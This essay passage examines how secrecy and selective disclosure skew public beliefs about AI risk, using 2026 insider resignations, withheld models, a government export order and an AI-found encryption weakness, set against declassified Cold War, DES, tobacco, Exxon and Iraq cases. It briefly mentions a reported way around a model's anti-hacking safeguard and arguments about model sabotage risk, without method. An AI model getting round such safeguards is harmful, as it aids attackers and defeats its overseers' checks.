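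O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and make it more extreme than researchers' own opinions. In their survey, 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, which supports the idea that the record is missing many calm opinions. But worries also varied with expectations. Of the 51 percent who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much, which fits their employers' interests, though they may also know the technology better.

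Most people invited to these surveys did not answer. About 5 percent of those O'Donovan and colleagues emailed finished the questionnaire, and 10 percent of those Field invited replied. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply to Field, the share of all invitees who think researchers should be concerned could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

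None of the published results shows how often researchers hide what they think. *Crying wolf* found in experiments that AI researchers hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters, but this concerns hidden worry, not hidden doubt. Pollsters could measure both with a list experiment, a method for sensitive subjects. One group sees four harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. A second group sees the same four plus a fifth, such as "I am more worried about AI than I admit in public". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 percent of researchers would be hiding some of their worry. A third group could see "I am less worried about AI than I let people think" as the fifth statement. If its average were 2.0, only about 10 percent would be hiding doubts, and researchers' public statements would probably make AI look safer than they believe it is.

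## Warnings and resignations that come without their evidence

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts about the danger of AI reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The coverage reported his conclusions but no test results or internal documents that readers could use to check them.

### Why conclusions get out more easily than evidence

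An employee who leaves an AI company worried has a reason to speak, because a warning might change what companies or governments do. The former employee can offer a general opinion such as "this is dangerous" without revealing a trade secret, but confidentiality rules still cover the evidence behind it.

An employee who leaves reassured has to follow the same confidentiality rules but has much less reason to speak publicly. A statement that the internal tests looked fine is not newsworthy, and it sounds like advertising if the person making it still owns shares in the company.

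Suppose 1,000 employees see a company's internal tests, which worry 100 of them and reassure the other 900. If 10 percent of the worried and 1 percent of the reassured speak publicly, outsiders will hear ten warnings and nine reassurances. Not having seen the tests, they may think insiders are about evenly divided.

Personal testimony can be more alarming than both the published evidence and the views of insiders as a whole. But the published evidence is incomplete, and it probably leaves out more bad news than good about how models behave. A warning that goes far beyond the published evidence may be an exaggeration, or it may be closer to the full evidence than anything an outsider can read.

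A single resignation is weaker evidence of danger at a large company than at a small one. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of quitting with a public warning if the danger is high, and a 1 in 3,000 chance if it is low. A company with 3,000 employees will have at least one such resignation in 95 percent of years if the danger is high and 63 percent if it is low, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. With 300 employees, the figures are 26 and 9.5 percent, and the ratio is 2.7. Five or more such resignations in one year at the larger company would have a ratio of about 50 if employees decided independently. But one resignation can encourage another, so the real ratio would be much lower.

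What the employee believed before joining also matters. Some people go to work on AI because they fear it. If such a person resigns with the same fear, outsiders learn little about what the company's files contain.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On September 8 he wrote on X that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected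 a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Most of this argument doesn't depend on secrets, since anyone can reason that a race encourages companies to cut corners. Coxon's work would also have shown him how quickly unreleased models were improving, which few outsiders could see. He wrote that progress was not slowing down, but the reports of his posts include no figures. The public doesn't know whether confidentiality stopped him from giving any, or whether he had any that would have persuaded a skeptic.

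Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, but some of Coxon's colleagues did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

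The replies make it unlikely that Coxon misrepresented what people at Anthropic believe. They are weaker evidence that those people are right, because colleagues who have read the same arguments can make the same mistake. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful than his percentage because he is in a position to know, it doesn't flatter his employer, and Anthropic could answer it by publishing a plan that other researchers found convincing.

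David Robinson published his warning a few weeks later, in an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as having led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he called for the kind of rigour found at nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guarantees periodic failures, which are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

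Robinson relied more than Coxon on evidence that outsiders can check. He pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI and outside groups had already documented. His claim that the company's culture is broken is harder to assess. He presumably knew what the safety reports left out, but the public can read only the finished versions.

OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. But employees who hear of such dismissals may well decide that sharing an opinion is safer than sharing a document.

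### Two models that their makers held back

A company can also issue a warning by refusing to release a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published a research paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI said it was not sure this was the right decision. Some researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger to get attention.

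OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, which let outsiders test the warning. The claim about the model's ability held up fairly well. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. The predicted harm was less apparent, and OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

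That outcome suggests the warning was too alarming about the near future, though the evidence is limited. Convincing fake text is hard to detect, and the delay may have given people time to prepare. Once OpenAI's critics had the model, they could at least base their arguments on it.

In spring 2026 Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from wide release. Outsiders did not have to wait for that release to get evidence, because the UK AI Security Institute tested the model. In April, it became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but it does not show that the model could have broken into a well-protected company.

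Other developers soon caught up. By July, Kimi K3 and the best closed models had each completed a similar simulated attack. Anthropic's warning about capability was therefore right, and a few months early. Nobody can test whether releasing Mythos Preview in April would have caused serious damage.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting its latest Mythos and Fable models to any country, or to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic took both models offline for all users.

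The main official reason became public because Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic instead said officials believed someone could bypass the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. According to the company, the bypass method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

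Officials could have kept the way around the safeguard secret and still said how serious the resulting flaws were, or whether they had seen a foreign military try to use the models. They did neither, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had discovered something new or had reconsidered a risk it already knew about. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

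The government could also have issued the order to gain leverage in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The order was apparently the Commerce Department's first use of this power over emerging technologies, and experts on export controls doubted that the power covered models that customers use remotely.

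More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their letter is some evidence that the danger was modest, though they may not have seen what officials had seen. The models returned on July 1, perhaps because Anthropic had fixed a real problem in 19 days, or perhaps because the two sides had agreed to a compromise over a minor one. The order should raise a reader's estimate of what the models could do, but by less than if the government had been on good terms with the company.

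### The encryption warning

In the week of November 30, 2026, outsiders could compare a published finding with a secret one on a closely related subject. That Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers examined the method and concluded that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which were already impractical.

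On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, but did not name the companies or the algorithms. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that a cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA quite rare.

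That same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, because a weakness may be years from practical use and still be a good reason to replace equipment now. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented the two messages as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government, although the NSA had signed the joint statement.

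Experts tried to work out the rest from hints. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their conclusions. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main kinds of encryption on the web. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone had found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that didn't need a quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

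The guidance could not settle the question. It listed several methods for operators to remove that the government had never approved for these systems, but included no claim that anyone had broken them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it also suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange advice if AI had made RSA useless. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the answer had promised to keep it secret and risked losing access to more information if they spoke.

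On December 3, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts believed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. There was no public evidence that it had, but the government was keeping the relevant findings secret, so the public would have seen none whether or not AI had cracked it.

Two days later Anthropic (2026) posted a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

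VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that companies and officials had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government had asked them to pause the work, and it was unclear whether all of them had. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public.

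For several months, the public record made AI look less capable at codebreaking than the companies and the NSA knew it to be. The warning corrected some of that bias toward complacency, but readers could still imagine something much worse. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to understand the week's announcements. An official felt the need to say that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not have to hoard food. Cryptographers had been able to judge how serious the lattice attack was within days because they could read it.

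### Reassuring insiders and convenient warnings

People who aren't worried also speak publicly, as the official response to the encryption scare shows. Companies and governments often have strong reasons to calm the public, and they pay people to write reassuring conclusions. Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches before he wrote one essay of warning. Anthropic's staff have also published long arguments, with much of the evidence attached, that the risk of sabotage by its models is very low.

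The asymmetry is therefore strongest among individuals who speak for themselves, though some of them publish reassuring views about current systems. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger, whose estimate of extinction risk made headlines, judged current models to be low-risk. The two opinions concern different systems, but the reassuring one got much less attention. Journalists and readers can make the public debate more alarming by focusing on an insider's warnings, even when the insider has also published reassuring views.

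A warning can also benefit the organisation that issues it, and some critics see AI companies' warnings as advertising. Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt, and resigning is an unlikely way to advertise. The June order may have strengthened the government's position against Anthropic. Officials who want organisations to replace their encryption quickly have an interest in making the danger sound urgent, though they had an equally strong interest in preventing a panic. Such motives don't make a warning false, but they make it less informative because the speaker might have issued it anyway.

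### What makes a bare claim informative

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that an action can reveal hidden information if it is easier for people who have the quality they claim than for people who don't. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. The company was preparing to go public, so his stake was probably valuable. Someone who thought the danger was invented would be unlikely to make that sacrifice, but someone who expected disaster within a few years might mind it less.

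Someone who gives something up to issue a warning is probably sincere, but may still be mistaken. The encryption case is a better test of whether a warning is right because the companies are acting on what they know. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That will take a lot of engineering work, and they would have little reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses were trivial. The 2027 date also suggests that they don't expect attackers to exploit the weaknesses within weeks.

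A claim is more useful if it is specific enough to turn out wrong. "These will soon be superhuman systems" has no deadline, so no test next year could refute it. But a single test could refute the claim that a model can take over a particular kind of network without help.

| Warning | Cost to the speaker | Could it be shown wrong? | What has come out since |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Criticism, offset by publicity | Yes, after release | Convincing text, little sign of misuse by November 2019 |
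| Mythos Preview | Lost sales, offset by publicity | Yes, on hacking ability | A government test supported the claim |
| June 12 order | Low | Only with the government's evidence | The models returned, but the evidence did not come out |
| Coxon | His equity | Mostly not yet | Colleagues agreed, without new evidence |
| Robinson | His job | Partly, from the record of incidents | No independent account of the culture |
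| Encryption | Early replacement of the companies' own systems | Not while the algorithms are secret | The companies confirmed weaknesses |

When a speaker's warning is later confirmed, there is also more reason to trust their other claims. Suppose half of the insiders who issue warnings are well informed and right 90 percent of the time, while the other half are alarmists and right 30 percent of the time. One confirmed warning raises the chance that a speaker is well informed from 50 to 75 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent. The inference is strongest between claims of the same kind. Anthropic's accuracy about Mythos is a reason to trust its next warning about hacking, but only a weak reason to trust its staff's estimates of the risk of human extinction.

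Speakers who can't publish their evidence yet could make it easier to check later. A company could write down its finding and publish a cryptographic hash with its warning. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the document. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but changing even one word would produce a different string. When the company released the document, anyone could confirm that it hadn't changed since the date of the warning. The company would also have to disclose how many documents it had hashed, because otherwise it could hash twenty predictions and release only the ones that came true.

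## What opened archives showed in earlier disputes about risk

Most of the evidence behind the warnings of 2026 is still secret, but the files on some older disputes about danger are now open, so we can compare what the public believed at the time with what it would have believed had it seen the hidden evidence. The four disputes below concern Soviet missiles, an encryption standard, the products of tobacco and oil companies, and Iraq's weapons.

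### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop projected that the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and the United States 70. Phillips (1959), a retired general, saw every reason to believe that the Soviets would reach these numbers. In *The Growing Missile Gap*, he suspected officials of playing down the danger and quoted a former defense secretary who had asked, "Why scare the people to death?" John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in at least nine speeches during the 1960 campaign, according to *Where the Missile Gap Went*.

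The government's secret estimates were lower than Alsop's but still much too high. They appear in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of declassified papers and essays edited by Bird and Bird.

| Estimate | Date made | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Alsop, in the press | July 1958 | 1,000 missiles |
| US intelligence, secret | February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| Army and Navy, secret dissent | August 1960 | About 50 |
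| US intelligence, secret | June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| US intelligence, secret | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in the middle of the year | Later analysis | 4 launchers |

Classification hid evidence that the missiles were not there. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956. By April 1960 an intelligence working group had assessed about 95 suspected launch sites, confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, and rated none of the others as probable. That August a satellite brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures still missed large areas, so analysts could not yet rule out a hidden force. Some Air Force officers claimed that the Soviets were keeping missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

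In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how a secret count of Soviet missile tests exposed the mistake. In August 1958, CIA director Allen Dulles told Senator Stuart Symington and Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Lanphier's company had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so either the CIA had missed a lot of tests or its forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong. Lanphier and Symington thought the CIA had missed tests, but over the following months the CIA came to doubt the forecast.

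Experts with security clearances could also be badly informed. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, whose analysts then relied on the Air Force's higher figures. To be cautious, they checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected the Soviets to have only 50.

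Secrecy therefore biased the public record toward alarm, though publishing the secret conclusions would have done little to correct it. If the government had published its February 1960 estimate without the evidence, readers would have expected 35 to 50 times as many launchers as the Soviets had. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* was closer, forecasting about 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. Readers would have learned more from the small number of tests, the lack of confirmed launch sites and the Army and Navy's doubts.

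The photographs would have helped President Eisenhower answer his critics, so keeping them secret did not serve his political interests. He told Senator Symington that the senator's sources could not know everything senior officials knew, but did not mention the U-2. Meanwhile, supporters of the Air Force, which stood to get more money if the Soviet threat was large, passed alarming claims to politicians. Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts made these claims harder to refute.

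The estimate that ended the dispute, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), also credits the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so it was less reassuring for Europeans. Analysts had become more confident of that figure while cutting their estimate of the number of ICBMs.

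### A suspicious encryption standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) protected bank transfers and other unclassified data. A team at IBM developed it around 1974, with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message using a secret key and eight lookup tables called S-boxes. The government published the whole procedure but not the reasons for the numbers in the tables. Many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the tables so that it could read other people's messages.

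The first official answer came from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence after a classified inquiry. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported, without publishing its evidence, that the NSA had not tampered with the design of the Data Encryption Standard. IBM had declined to share all its design criteria because, it said, the NSA had asked it to keep some test findings private. Outsiders could not check either statement.

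Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, finally gave the explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He revealed that IBM's team knew by 1974 about a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it independently and published it around 1990.

An attacker using this method encrypts two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the same key into both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to an S-box. If a particular input difference often produces the same output difference, the attacker can trace a likely pattern of differences through the rounds and use it to work out the key.

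IBM chose the tables to make such patterns rare. The attacker's best pattern survives two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. It has to hold for 12 rounds, which means succeeding six times in a row:

(35/8,192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 160 trillion

The attacker therefore needs roughly 160 trillion messages of their own choosing, encrypted on a machine that contains the secret key. If the tables had allowed odds of 1 in 50 for each pair of rounds, about 16 billion messages would have been enough.

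Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone could check his explanation against the published tables and Biham and Shamir's attack. The secret reasons were reassuring about DES but alarming about other ciphers, because the same attack worked against many of them. Researchers later used related methods to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. By keeping the attack secret, IBM and the NSA had made DES look weaker than it was and some of its rivals look stronger.

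Critics also worried that the key was too short, and the once-hidden history supported them. DES has a 56-bit key, so an attacker can break it by trying all of its roughly 72 quadrillion possible keys. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do this in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

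The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. It also reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure for at least five to ten years. An account reproduced by SolarSPELL, a digital library, adds that the NSA tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 before settling on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys to try, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to search for than a 64-bit one, and a 48-bit key would have been 65,536 times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

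### Tobacco and oil

In a private 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they believed it was not. A leak that year made thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files public, and lawsuits later opened millions of pages from the industry. Independent scientists had by then established that smoking was deadly and addictive, so the files changed people's opinions of the companies more than of cigarettes.

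The record on Exxon allows a more exact comparison, because its scientists made predictions that could later be checked. Journalists revealed in 2015 that the company's scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature projections.

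Between 63 and 83 percent of ExxonMobil's warming projections were accurate, depending on the measure. A projection counted as accurate if its difference from observed temperatures fell within the margin of error. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. They also predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In public, ExxonMobil emphasised uncertainty, disparaged climate models and claimed not to know whether human-caused warming was detectable.

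But the company had published some of this science. Of the twelve documents, five were papers in the scientific literature and seven were internal memos. Academic and government scientists were also publishing projections that matched Exxon's. People who already trusted those scientists would have learned little new about the climate from the memos, while people who trusted the company's public statements would have learned a great deal.

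The 16 projections were also not all independent pieces of evidence, because Exxon's scientists often worked with outside researchers and four of the projections came from models the company had neither built nor run. The memos are stronger evidence that the company's public doubts were insincere than that the planet would warm.

### Iraq's weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the US government told the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Officials described some of their intelligence but kept most of it secret, so outsiders had to decide how far to trust them. Search teams later found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

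The secret evidence on Iraq's weapons programmes was much weaker than the public claims suggested. The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* quotes an intelligence estimate from October 2002 in which the agencies admitted they lacked specific information on many important aspects of the programmes. The claim about mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story.

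Suppose a reader took the government's confidence as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, but would have used a ratio of 2 after reading the caveats and learning how few sources there were. Keeping those details secret made the reader's odds five times higher than they would otherwise have been, a tilt toward alarm of about 1.6. Publishing them would have made the case look weak but would not have proved that the weapons did not exist, and the analysts who had access to this material still believed that they did.

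As with the missile estimates, many people with security clearances had made the same mistake. The commission's co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, suggested that a steady stream of exaggerated intelligence had misled the president too, although the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used it. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission acknowledged that American intelligence on weapons in North Korea and Iran was not much better.

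### Why these cases do not give a reliable average

The tobacco and oil companies hid evidence of danger, while governments hid both alarming and reassuring evidence. One likely reason is that a company can use a reassuring result to sell its product, so it has little reason to keep one secret. A government that wants to protect a spy plane or a codebreaking method hides what it learns from them, whether the news is good or bad.

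But these cases are well known because their files were surprising. If a company's private research had matched its public statements, few journalists would have written about it. Lawyers also open files mainly when somebody has been hurt, so a company whose product turned out to be safe may never have to release its memos. Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because more of its projections were public than any other company's, and because it had actively challenged climate science. Those are sensible reasons to study ExxonMobil, but they make it a poor guide to companies in general.

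Tobacco and oil are weaker evidence that corporate secrecy usually hides danger if disputes are more likely to become famous when the files reveal danger. Suppose one person thinks secrecy hides danger in 80 percent of disputes and another thinks it does so in 50 percent. If tobacco and oil were a random sample, finding hidden danger in both would favour the first view by 0.64 to 0.25, or about 2.6 to 1. But if a dispute is ten times as likely to become famous when the files reveal danger, the first person should expect hidden danger in 98 percent of famous disputes and the second in 91 percent. Finding it in both cases then favours the first view by only about 1.15 to 1.

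Governments also choose what to release. One stated aim of the CIA office that published the missile files is to showcase the agency's contributions to national security, and CIA analysts and satellites helped correct the Air Force on the missile gap. Some lines of the September 1961 estimate are still secret. IBM's account of DES came out after the attack was public, and the explanation reflected well on the designers. If the designers had built in a trap door, they would have had much less reason to publish.

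The sample would have made government secrecy look more sinister if it had included Dual_EC_DRBG instead of DES. Cryptographers also suspected a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US government approved as a standard in 2006. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had put one there.

The four disputes refute the rule that secret files always contain the worst news, since one exception is enough, but they can't show how often secrecy hides danger. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose a set of files before knowing the contents, such as everything an agency declassified in a given year, and count the unremarkable files too.

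### How AI differs

The comparison with tobacco is weakest for long-run danger. Cigarette executives denied that their product was harmful, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that theirs could cause human extinction. The public would therefore learn little from a leaked memo in which AI executives worried about extinction, but would be surprised by one in which they called the danger exaggerated. That second memo would suggest that their public statements had made the record too alarming.

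When the risk is a fault in a current product, AI companies are more like the companies in these earlier disputes, because candour hurts them too. A company can publish some alarming research without being candid overall. Exxon's scientists published accurate climate projections while the company publicly cast doubt on climate science.

When Exxon's scientists made their private projections in 1982, other scientists could study the same climate and reach similar conclusions. Outsiders cannot independently check an unreleased AI model in this way.
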